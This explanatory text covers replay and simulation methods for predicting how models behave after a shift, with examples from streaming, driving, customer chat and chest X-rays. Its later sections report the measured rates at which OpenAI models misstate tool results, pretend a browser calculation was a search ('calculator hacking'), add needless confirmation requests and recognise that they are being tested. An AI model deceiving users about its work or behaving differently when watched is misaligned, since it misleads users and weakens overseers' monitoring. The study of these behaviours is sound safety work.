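So far the shop's model has read one message and picked one department. Suppose the shop adds a chat assistant, a language model that talks with customers and can issue refunds. A case is now a whole conversation, and the customer's second message depends on how the assistant answered her first.

In one recorded conversation, a customer writes that the shop charged her card twice for the kettle she ordered on 3 May. The assistant asks whether both payments came from the same card, she answers "yes, same card", and the assistant refunds one of them. The owner shortens the first message to "charged twice pls refund" and replays the conversation. The assistant now sensibly asks which order she means, but the next line in the record is still "yes, same card". The assistant can't find an order from that, the record ends, and the owner counts the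 replay as a failure. A real customer would have answered "the kettle" and got her money back.

Fixed later turns can also hide a mistake. Suppose the recorded assistant asked for the order number and the customer gave it. If the assistant doesn't ask for the number after the shortened message, the customer's recorded reply supplies it anyway.

The customer's second message is u₂ = g(a₁, r), where a₁ is the assistant's first reply and r is everything about her that the test doesn't change. If the test changes the reply to a₁′, it needs g(a₁′, r), but the record contains only g(a₁, r). The recorded second message is therefore wrong for the test, even if the recurrence assumption holds perfectly for r. In the Werewolf games, the researchers could run the other players again because they were language models, but the shop can't do that with its customers.

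### Recorded network speeds

Engineers who test network software have the same problem. A video player downloads a film in short chunks, and an algorithm picks the picture quality of each one. Better quality means a larger file, and the picture freezes if a download takes longer than the video already in store. To test a new algorithm, engineers usually take the download speeds from old sessions and calculate

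bₜ₊₁ = max(0, bₜ − sₜ/cₜ) + T,

where b is the number of seconds of video in store, s the size of the next file, c the recorded speed and T the length of a chunk.

But c depends partly on the old algorithm. A connection takes time to reach full speed, and a small file may finish downloading before then, so an algorithm that picks small files leads to lower recorded speeds on the same line. Suppose a line can carry 5 megabits per second, and small files download at half that speed and large files at 80% of it. An old session with small files has a recorded speed of 2.5 megabits per second. The new algorithm picks a 10-megabit file when the player has three seconds of video stored. At the recorded speed, the download takes four seconds, so the simulator predicts a one-second freeze. On the real line, the large file would download at 4 megabits per second and take 2.5 seconds, so the video wouldn't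 freeze.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) uses a randomised trial to remove the old algorithm's influence. In the simplest case, speed = a × u, where a depends on the file size and u on the line. Half the viewers get an algorithm that always picks small files, and the other half one that always picks large files. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of lines, so the ratio of their average speeds is the ratio of the two a's. If the averages are 3 and 4.8, the ratio is 1.6, and the speed of 2.5 recorded with a small file becomes 4.0 with a large one. This is Pearl's three-step procedure again: infer what is particular to the line, change the choice and recompute the rest.

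Real algorithms mix file sizes, and lines differ in more than one way, so CausalSim replaces the ratio with three neural networks:

- An extractor estimates the state of the line, u, from the file choice and the recorded speed.
- A discriminator guesses from that estimate alone which algorithm was running.
- A predictor calculates the player's next state from its current state, the file choice and the estimate.

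Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the other two. The extractor minimises

prediction error − κ × (discriminator's error),

where κ sets the balance. The extractor therefore does better when the discriminator does worse. Because viewers got their algorithms at random, an estimate that reveals the algorithm must still contain some of its influence. To simulate a new algorithm, CausalSim goes through an old session chunk by chunk, estimates u from the record, lets the new algorithm choose a file and calculates what follows.

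The data came from Puffer, a research system that assigns each streaming session to an algorithm at random. Alomar and colleagues used more than 230,000 sessions collected over ten months, using five algorithms. They left each of three algorithms out of the training data in turn and predicted its performance from the other sessions. CausalSim's estimates of the share of time viewers spent waiting were off by 2% to 28%. The simple formula was off by 49% to 68%, and a neural network trained without the correction was off by 29% to 187%. The uncorrected network did slightly better than CausalSim in about 30% of comparisons, but these were easy ones, in which the old and new algorithms made similar choices. CausalSim also ranked two nearly equal algorithms in the wrong order.

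The researchers then tested CausalSim on a live system. Viewers had waited 82% longer with one Puffer algorithm, BOLA1, than with another, BBA. Suspecting that poor settings were to blame, the researchers tried more than 150 variants of the two algorithms in simulation over two days. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the best BOLA1 variant, while the simple formula predicted that the variant would stall a third more than BBA. When Puffer ran the variant, BBA stalled 43% more. This was only one deployment, and the mix of viewers had changed since the first trial, but an engineer relying on the simple formula would have rejected the better algorithm.

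CausalSim can also handle problems where fixed replay makes no sense, such as sending computing jobs to servers of different speeds, because a job's recorded time depends on the server that ran it. In an artificial test with eight servers, its median error in processing time was 24%, compared with 124% for the uncorrected network.

The method needs a randomised trial of several sufficiently different algorithms, and it needs u to stay the same whatever the algorithm does. The shop would struggle to meet either requirement. Alomar and colleagues say the method can't simulate a change in how a network routes its traffic, because a new route has different conditions. In a conversation, u would include the customer's patience, which an unhelpful reply reduces.

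### Recorded traffic

Developers of self-driving cars record real drives and then test a new planner, the software that chooses the car's path, in the recorded scenes. Under log replay, every other vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it. Log replay can also make a planner look better than it is. For example, a driver at a junction may have waited because the original car was approaching fast. If the new planner approaches more slowly, a real driver would take the gap, but the recorded one keeps waiting.

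*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) collects 2,636 eight-second scenes in which the car leaves its recorded path, for example by turning another way, changing lanes or driving faster. With replayed traffic, at least one vehicle collided with the car in 83% of the scenes. This isn't the rate for ordinary tests, because the benchmark uses paths chosen to force other drivers to react. But it does show that log replay breaks down when a planner does something substantially new.

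The alternative is reactive traffic, in which software moves the other vehicles in response to the car. Zhang and colleagues tested six models that had learned to do this from recorded driving. Under log replay, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scene hit the car and were at fault. With the learned models, the average was between 0.14 and 0.62. The three best models averaged only about 0.01 when they also controlled the car, because a model that moves every vehicle can coordinate them, but more than ten times as many when they didn't control it. Imitating recorded traffic closely is therefore weak evidence that a model will react well to something that isn't in the recording. The absolute figures may be too high, since the car in these tests follows a fixed path and can't brake to avoid a collision.

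The choice of reactive traffic can also change which planner scores highest. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) scores the same planners in two kinds of traffic. In the older kind, each vehicle follows a simple rule for keeping its distance from the one in front. In the newer kind, a learned model moves the vehicles that interact most with the car, and the rest follow their recorded paths. The scores below combine safety, comfort and progress on a set of difficult scenes.

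| Who drives the car | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a planner built on rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |

PDM-Closed beat both learned planners in rule-based traffic and lost to both in learned traffic. On a random set of scenes, it stayed ahead in both kinds of traffic, though its lead over Diffusion-Planner shrank from 8 points to 2.

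The first row suggests that the learned traffic is more realistic. The human driver's path comes from a real drive, yet among rule-based vehicles it scored worse than PDM-Closed, probably because those vehicles don't make room as the real drivers did. It is still unclear which planner is better on a real road. The traffic model and Diffusion-Planner have similar designs, which may favour that planner, and Peng and colleagues had no real-road results to compare with.

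Some researchers deliberately keep log replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with log replay, because otherwise the score would mix the errors of the car's software with those of the traffic model. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses recorded traffic even for training, because its reward depends on the recorded driver's path, which is a sensible guide only if other road users move as they did in the recording. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays real traffic and simulates what the car's sensors would see. It lists realism and repeatable results among the advantages, and notes that reactive models can be unstable or unrealistic.

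These are good reasons as long as the car stays near its recorded path. A tester can measure how far it strays in each scene and report the scenes with large departures separately. If two planners differ only in those scenes, she can't use log replay to determine which is better.

### Simulated customers

The conversational counterpart of reactive traffic is a simulated customer, usually a language model told to play one. The owner could give it the details of a real case and let it talk to her assistant in short messages, answering whatever the assistant asked. Two 2026 studies measured how closely simulated customers resemble real people.

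*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated customers, all talking to the same assistant. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles requests to an airline and a shop. Of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of the people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also tended to supply details before anybody asked. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a person returning an air purifier who typed just a name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was and needed eight turns. GPT-4o finished the same task in three turns and thanked the assistant.

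The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. A shop that wanted three-quarters of requests to succeed might release the assistant based on the simulation and then miss its target by 11 points. Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean a simulator is more realistic.

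Newer models won't necessarily simulate people more realistically. More capable models did this better in the GPT family, but not reliably in the others. Prompting the simulator with the study's findings about how people behave made some of its habits more human on 50 tasks, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people in the study were also paid to play a part, and somebody who has really lost 80 dollars may be less patient than they were.

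Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this last problem by using records from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent talked with real customers, mostly parents acting for their adult children. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 led to a payment. Chen cut off a sample of 374 conversations at several points and had the simulator write the customer's next message from everything said so far. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way, for example as resisting or considering.

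Among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages showed the customer considering the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much it cost.

Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because Chen grouped customers by what they did later. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far. Fifty now write "no thanks" and leave, and the other fifty ask the price and buy. Because the conversations were identical up to that point, a perfect simulator writes "no thanks" half the time for everybody. Resistance then appears to fall from 100% to 50% among the non-buyers and rise from 0% to 50% among the buyers.

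Chen's simulated buyers, however, resisted slightly less than the real ones, at 13.6% against 16.0%. If buyers and non-buyers count equally, about 21% of real messages and 14% of simulated ones showed resistance, so the simulator was too agreeable, though by less than the figures for non-buyers alone suggest. The clearest evidence, which doesn't depend on this grouping, is that 45.3% of real customers were considering the purchase after a sales pitch, against 75.2% of simulated ones. A company that used this simulator to choose a sales technique would overestimate how well pitching works.

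The same point weakens another of Chen's conclusions. When the prompt said that the customer could be uninterested or impatient, the average error nearly disappeared, but the simulator became a little too keen for non-buyers and too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. A perfect simulator would show the same pattern, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks. The study covers one service and only the next message, so it can't show how errors build up over a conversation.

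*Sell More, Play Less* (2026) trains a model to play a sales customer instead of relying on instructions. The training is meant to keep the customer resisting over several turns, since an ordinary model tends to drop the role.

### Replaying one turn

The owner can avoid simulating anyone if she tests only the assistant's next reply. She copies a real conversation up to some customer message, alters that message in the copy, and runs the assistant once on each version. The earlier turns come from the real conversation, and the test ends with the reply.

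Li, Bianchi and colleagues turned to this method after simulation failed in their study *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026). They had people solve a puzzle in the board game Othello with a chat assistant's help, then two more without it. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better on their own afterwards, while those who just asked for the next move tended to do worse. The researchers wanted to know whether the way people wrote changed the assistant's replies.

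They first simulated 270 whole conversations, using language models to play many kinds of people and 14 real messages as examples of style. The style matched well by an automatic measure, but the behaviour did not match. With real people, thinking aloud more than halved the odds that the assistant would name the best move, but with simulated people it more than doubled them.

So the researchers went back to the real messages and had a language model rewrite them one at a time, keeping the earlier conversation, the board and the assistant the same. For example, "Would a7 be a good move now?" became "What would be a good move now?"

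| Change to the message | What the reply does | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| From asking about the next move to asking about the last one | Describes the board | 16% | 94% |
| From proposing a move to asking for one | Names the best move | 46% | 94% |
| From asking for a move to proposing one | Names the best move | 94% | 74% |

The first two changes had effects in the same direction on all four assistant models tested, but the sizes varied. Asking for a move instead of proposing one raised the share of direct answers by 18 points with one model and by 55 with another. The increase can only be small for a model that already names the move nearly every time.

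The first result is less surprising than it looks, because a question about the last move is a different request, not just a different wording. The classification of replies as board descriptions was also fairly rough, since the software and a human coder agreed only moderately. Li and colleagues claim only that wording can change the assistant's immediate reply, not that it changes how well people play later, which replaying a single turn could not show.

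A one-turn replay is slightly unrealistic when the conversation has earlier messages. If the owner shortens only the third message, the customer seems to have written two full messages at a desk and then switched to phone style. If she shortens all three but keeps the assistant's recorded replies, those replies may mention details the customer no longer gave. The test works best on the first message, which has no history.

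### When one step is enough

One-turn replay is enough when only the reply matters. The owner can use it to check whether the assistant asks for an order number when the message lacks one, whether it promises a refund that the rules forbid, or whether a new version handles short messages better.

If the customer would have responded to the assistant's reply to the altered message as they did to the recorded reply, she can also replay the next turn, using the customer's recorded second message. She can continue until the assistant does something that the customer would have answered differently. Language models rarely repeat themselves word for word, so her staff would have to judge which replies are equivalent. If the assistant also looks up orders, the order system's results have to match the assistant's requests, which OpenAI's researchers handle by simulating the tools.

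Suppose she does this for 1,000 conversations in which the assistant originally settled 800 requests. In 940 of them nothing important changes, so they end as recorded. The other 60 break off partway, and the assistant had originally settled 45 of those. After the change, the assistant will settle between 755 requests, if all 60 now fail, and 815, if all 60 succeed. If the shop needs 75%, the assistant meets that on this set of cases. If it needs 78%, the result depends on the 60, and the staff could play those customers themselves to find out.

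This method stops working when many conversations break off. If one in ten of the remaining conversations breaks off at each turn, only 59% last five turns, and those are likely to be the simple ones. A redesigned assistant that opens every conversation with a different question leaves almost nothing to replay after the first message.

To compare many versions of an assistant, Zhou and colleagues recommend a broad test with simulated customers, then a smaller one with people on easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Tallam suggests in the Hindustan Times first checking the simulator against the company's own records, including dropped calls and chats that customers abandoned after one message. A simulator can be useful for choosing a version if the same version does best in simulated and real conversations, even if the simulated success rates are too high.

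The shop needs a live trial when the outcome depends on what people do over several turns, such as whether they give up, buy something or write again the next day. For example, some real customers will close the app if the assistant asks an extra question. A one-turn replay won't show this, and a simulated customer will answer politely. The owner can start with a small random share of her customers, so that a bad version affects few of them. If she splits them among several versions, she also sees how real customers react to different replies, which old conversations with a single assistant can't show her.

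## Checking the results against real shifts

The owner can check her forecast only once customers are using the app. Researchers can check theirs sooner by choosing a shift that has already happened, predicting its effect from older or altered inputs, and comparing the prediction with the real shifted data. They have checked few tests of altered inputs this way, and tests on photographs have the longest record of such checks. Leest and colleagues predicted the effects of real differences between populations, but they added the recording faults themselves.

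### Damaged photographs and new photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. A common way to test a classifier's robustness is to damage ImageNet's test photographs with noise, blur or artificial fog and count the new errors. The old labels still apply, so the photographs don't need relabelling. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions to see whether those that cope with such damage also cope with unedited photographs from other sources. One of these sources was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

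A fair comparison has to allow for how good each classifier was to begin with. Suppose classifier A falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the new photographs, and classifier B falls from 90% to 76%. B is still slightly better on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary classifier that scores x. They estimated β from 78 classifiers whose developers had made no special effort at robustness. If such classifiers usually fall from 80% to 70%, A's effective robustness is 5 points.

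Among the other classifiers, effective robustness to damaged pictures had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to the new photographs, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. No single kind of damage was a consistent predictor. Brightness changes and blur were better predictors than most, but training a classifier on brightened or blurred pictures didn't make it substantially more robust to the new photographs.

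In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for a set of image corruptions that better predicts how classifiers handle natural shifts. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, putting two together when training on one tended to help with the other. They then measured how well a classifier's average loss of accuracy on a set of corrupted pictures predicted its loss on five sets of natural ones, including sketches and objects photographed from odd angles. Six corruptions from only two groups gave an average correlation of 0.67, six from all six groups gave 0.72, and eighteen spread evenly over the groups gave 0.75. ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark of fifteen corruptions, gave 0.70. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C did better than the balanced sets, at 0.86 against 0.79, and they couldn't explain why.

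These correlations are much higher than 0.24, but the two studies measure different things. Laugros and colleagues compare raw accuracy losses across 21 classifiers, while Taori and colleagues first remove the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. A classifier that is better overall may lose less accuracy on every kind of picture, which alone would raise the correlation.

Both studies damage inputs in general ways, without trying to reproduce a particular shift. Similarly, a shop owner who tested her classifier on typing errors because they were easy to add would learn how it handles typing errors, and perhaps a little about its general robustness. A replay test reproduces one specified shift, so it should better predict how the model performs under that shift.

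### Redrawing X-rays

Stammel and colleagues tested this on PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using images from only one scanner manufacturer, and wanted to know how each classifier would do on the other manufacturer's images.

Their image generator follows Pearl's three steps. They trained it on X-rays labelled with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex, but not the diagnosis. To alter an image, the software keeps the hidden values meant to hold the patient's anatomy and replaces the scanner label, the recorded sex, or both.

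Patients who visit one scanner may differ from those who visit another, which could distort the comparison with real images. Stammel and colleagues therefore selected real images from the other group so that each combination of age band and pneumonia status was as common as in the ordinary test. They made the redrawn set the same size, with the same share of pneumonia cases. They compared redrawing with five simple edits at a fixed strength: changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (the curve that sets how light the mid-tones look), and blur.

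They trained three types of classifier, three times each, on data from each side of the divide, which makes 18 classifiers for a scanner test. For each classifier, they compared the change in average precision on the redrawn images with the change on the real ones. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier ranks patients with pneumonia above patients without it. For mammograms, where the task is to rate breast density in four categories, they used AUC instead.

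| What changed | Correlation, redrawn images | Correlation, best simple edit | Kendall's τ, redrawn images | Right direction, redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | 96% |

Classifiers performed worse when moved from one manufacturer's scanners to the other's, and better when moved the opposite way. Tests on the redrawn images predicted both changes. A simple edit such as sharpening could not, because it is the same edit whichever way the classifier moves.

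Despite the correlation of 0.93, the redrawn images predicted only which way each group of classifiers would move and roughly how far. There is no sign that they could pick the best of the nine classifiers within a group. Kendall's τ, which looks only at rankings, is the share of classifier pairs that two measures order the same way minus the share they order differently. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, and 81 of these combine a classifier from the group whose performance fell with one from the group whose performance rose. A test that identified only which group would gain, and guessed the rest, would average a τ of 81/153, or 0.53. The redrawn images had a τ of 0.49. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which is higher than knowing the groups alone could give, so in that test the redrawn images did help to rank individual classifiers.

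The accuracy of the predicted sizes also varied with the direction of the scanner shift. In one direction, the redrawn images were off by 0.017 on average, against 0.041 for the best simple edit. In the other, they were off by 0.032, and plain blur by 0.031.

Performance on mammograms was harder to predict. Stammel and colleagues trained on one scanner model and tested on three others. The redrawn images nearly always gave the right direction of change but understated the fall in performance, most of all for the Senograph 2000D, where their average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 of the best simple edit. For the Lorad Selenia the simple edits were slightly closer, and for the Clearview CSm the redrawn images were much better, at 0.003 against 0.013.

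The image generator's training data also included images from every scanner in the experiment, including the target scanners, though none from the patients in the test. The generator couldn't have redrawn an X-ray for a scanner missing from that data, so a hospital using the method needs a supply of images from the new scanner. Those images don't need diagnoses, which are usually the expensive part.

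The matching also limits the result. Stammel and colleagues gave the real images the same mix of ages and diagnoses as the originals, which made part of the recurrence assumption true by construction. That is right for testing whether the redrawing imitates a scanner, but a hospital whose new scanner is in a clinic for elderly patients would still have to correct for the different patients. Stammel and colleagues add that they have to assume they know what causes what in an image, and that an edit to recorded sex may also change other things that tend to go with it, such as how staff position the patient. They recommend using the redrawn images to compare classifiers under shifts that the generator's data cover, and don't expect the images to predict exact performance after deployment.

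### Old conversations and a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation runs a new model on unaltered inputs from past conversations. This tests the recurrence assumption directly, because after the new model is released, researchers can compare its behaviour in new conversations with its behaviour in the old ones.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate at which model X misbehaves in conversations that people had with model Y. Before releasing X, they draw random user messages from Y's traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and have X write the next reply. They search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, choose a fixed grading prompt for each kind they track, and count how often each kind occurs. They use r(X → Y) as their forecast of r(X), the rate after release. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with X.

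The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The twenty kinds of misbehaviour include forbidden content, such as hateful or extremist text, and forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, meaning the team fixed them before any member had seen the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

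One competing forecast came from OpenAI's usual safety test, which collects past conversations that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at nine kinds of forbidden content over three launches and found 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in 7.

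Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model had given a bad reply in the test, so it predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, replay got 9 out of 10 right and the usual test got 7. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, replay got 20 right and the usual test got 16. Replay's larger advantage is among the rates that changed a lot, and a team can't tell in advance which those will be.

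The forecasts of the rates themselves were fairly close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The second rival was the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the prediction that the simulation would beat it, and they scored both with the binomial log loss:

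loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K the number of bad replies among N. On average, the loss is smallest for a forecaster who gives the true rate. For GPT-5.4 the simulation had the lower loss on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it was better overall. Here are some of the forecasts, in replies per 100,000:

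| Kind of misbehaviour | Old model, real rate | Forecast for new model | New model, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Facts the model's own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that misstated tool results would triple, which a forecast of no change could not do. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose. These two results nearly cancel in the average, because the log loss gives common kinds of misbehaviour much more weight than rare ones. For the same factor of error, a kind that occurs 300 times in 100,000 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as one that occurs three times, so the overall result depends heavily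 on a few common kinds. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the next model, OpenAI says it suspects that removing personal details from conversations makes its graders flag fabricated facts where there are none.

The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This would be expected of a forecast with some error, since that error is larger than the change when a rate hardly changes.

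### Imperfect replay or changed inputs

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The predicted rate of 1.7 in 100,000 was about 21 times too low. However, the same method could have been used to find the behaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release.

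Williams and colleagues could find out where such errors came from. After the release of GPT-5.4, they ran it again on its own conversations as well as on its predecessor's, and so could split each error in two:

forecast / real rate = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)].

The first ratio compares the same model on old and new inputs, with the same replay software, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The second compares a replay of the new conversations with real use, so it measures the effect of imperfect replay. Suppose a model misbehaves 40 times in 100,000 in real use, 20 times when replayed on the new conversations, and 25 times when replayed on the old ones. The forecast from the old conversations is then 25/40, or about 0.63, of the real rate. Imperfect replay halved the forecast, and the difference in inputs raised it by a quarter, which partly offset the first error.

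For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from imperfect replay. With perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is the best available evidence that old inputs can stand in for new ones, which is encouraging for anyone with a faithful copy of the live system.

But it covers an easy case, because GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 in the same product and the new conversations took place within a few months of the old ones. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence about a step change in what a model can do, which is the kind of change the shop's app represents.

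The researchers sampled old conversations from a large window of past traffic, but later suspected that using only the most recent traffic might have been better. For the typical category, a model's rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. Updates to the system's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, so the comparison is imperfect. The graders are also a weak point, because they rely on reading the model's reasoning to detect deception, and a future model may reason less openly.

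OpenAI has since worked on the replay. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates of forbidden content within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones in the median category. The company also changed its forecast, which now compares simulations of the new and old models so that replay faults that affect both equally cancel out. On this basis it expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad replies on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It tested for differences at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, which can produce about one false alarm on average across ten categories.

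### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that CHIVE also uses. These are chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public, so most of the inputs were two or three years old. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In predicting which of two models would show a given kind of misbehavior more often, the WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

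*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Old public conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although people wrote them before that behavior existed. But the forecasts were much less precise than an average suggests, since the range containing 95% of them extended to a factor of 11 above or below the real rate.

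The forecasts were worst for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as promising to work in the background, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Short chats contain few situations where a model could lie about a long task, and weighting the chats differently would not add more. The shop has the same problem with outage messages.

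Outside testers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, so Williams and colleagues tested the effect of hiding it from their graders. For the kinds of misbehaviour that involve deception or similar faults, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance.

### Simulated tools, and whether the model notices

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tool results, much as a model simulating a customer writes the customer's replies. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI's own staff, all with the full state of the code saved.

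They gave the simulating model four kinds of help: the original run, so that the same request could get the same answer; the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands; a database of past tool requests and results; and read-only access to network services. They then showed a language model the real run and the simulated one in random order and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulating model had no help, the judging model picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

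A similar check measures whether the model under test detects that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made the conventional tests recognisable. In 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, the model's private reasoning included a statement that somebody was testing its alignment, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming.

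Models have more trouble recognizing a test built from recorded inputs, but this advantage may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. The new model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. A judge picked the simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was still hard to tell from real work, though easier than before.

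The original runs came from several models, so the 0.76% isn't a fair baseline for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's result. The difference between 9.6% and 2.8% is harder to dismiss, because both models had the same starting points. GPT-6 Astra may just be more inclined to comment on tests, or it may be better at noticing simulated tools. How often it comments on tests in real use would distinguish the two. In the replay, GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious misalignment flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. The gap was about as large when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned an evaluation. This is some reassurance, but a model could notice the test without mentioning it.

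### Recording a forecast and scoring it

A team that runs a replay test before a shift can do what Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. It writes the forecast down, waits and scores it. The shop's owner should record the following before she releases the app:

- the accuracy she expects on phone messages, with a range, for each kind of message as well as overall
- what she would have predicted without the test, such as no change from 90%
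- which messages will count, for example a random 1,000 from the second and third weeks
- who will decide the right department for each of them, ideally staff who can't see the classifier's choice
- the scoring rule
- the exact classifier, altered copies and programs behind the forecast

She should skip the first week because many early messages will come from people trying the app out. Williams and colleagues also began counting seven days after release and stopped at day 21.

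OpenAI's experience shows how easily such a record goes wrong. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later it discovered that it had registered one of the old model's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. Correcting it cut the simulation's wins over the no-change forecast from 12 of 20 to 11 and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The team published all three stages. The trouble was worse with the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI published forecasts for it, changed the software substantially, and then had to report that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. Keeping the old software working, or rerunning both sides of the comparison on the new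 software, would have avoided this.

Suppose the owner forecast 87% on phone messages and the classifier gets 819 of the 1,000 right. The log loss is 0.483 for her forecast, 0.503 for "no change", and 0.473 for a perfect forecast of 81.9%. Her forecast was well off, but it removed about two-thirds of the avoidable loss. For a single figure like this, she could just as well report that she missed by 5 points and "no change" missed by 8. Log loss is more useful for many forecasts at once, or for rare events, where a forecast that misses by a few hundredths of a point may be wrong by a factor of 20.

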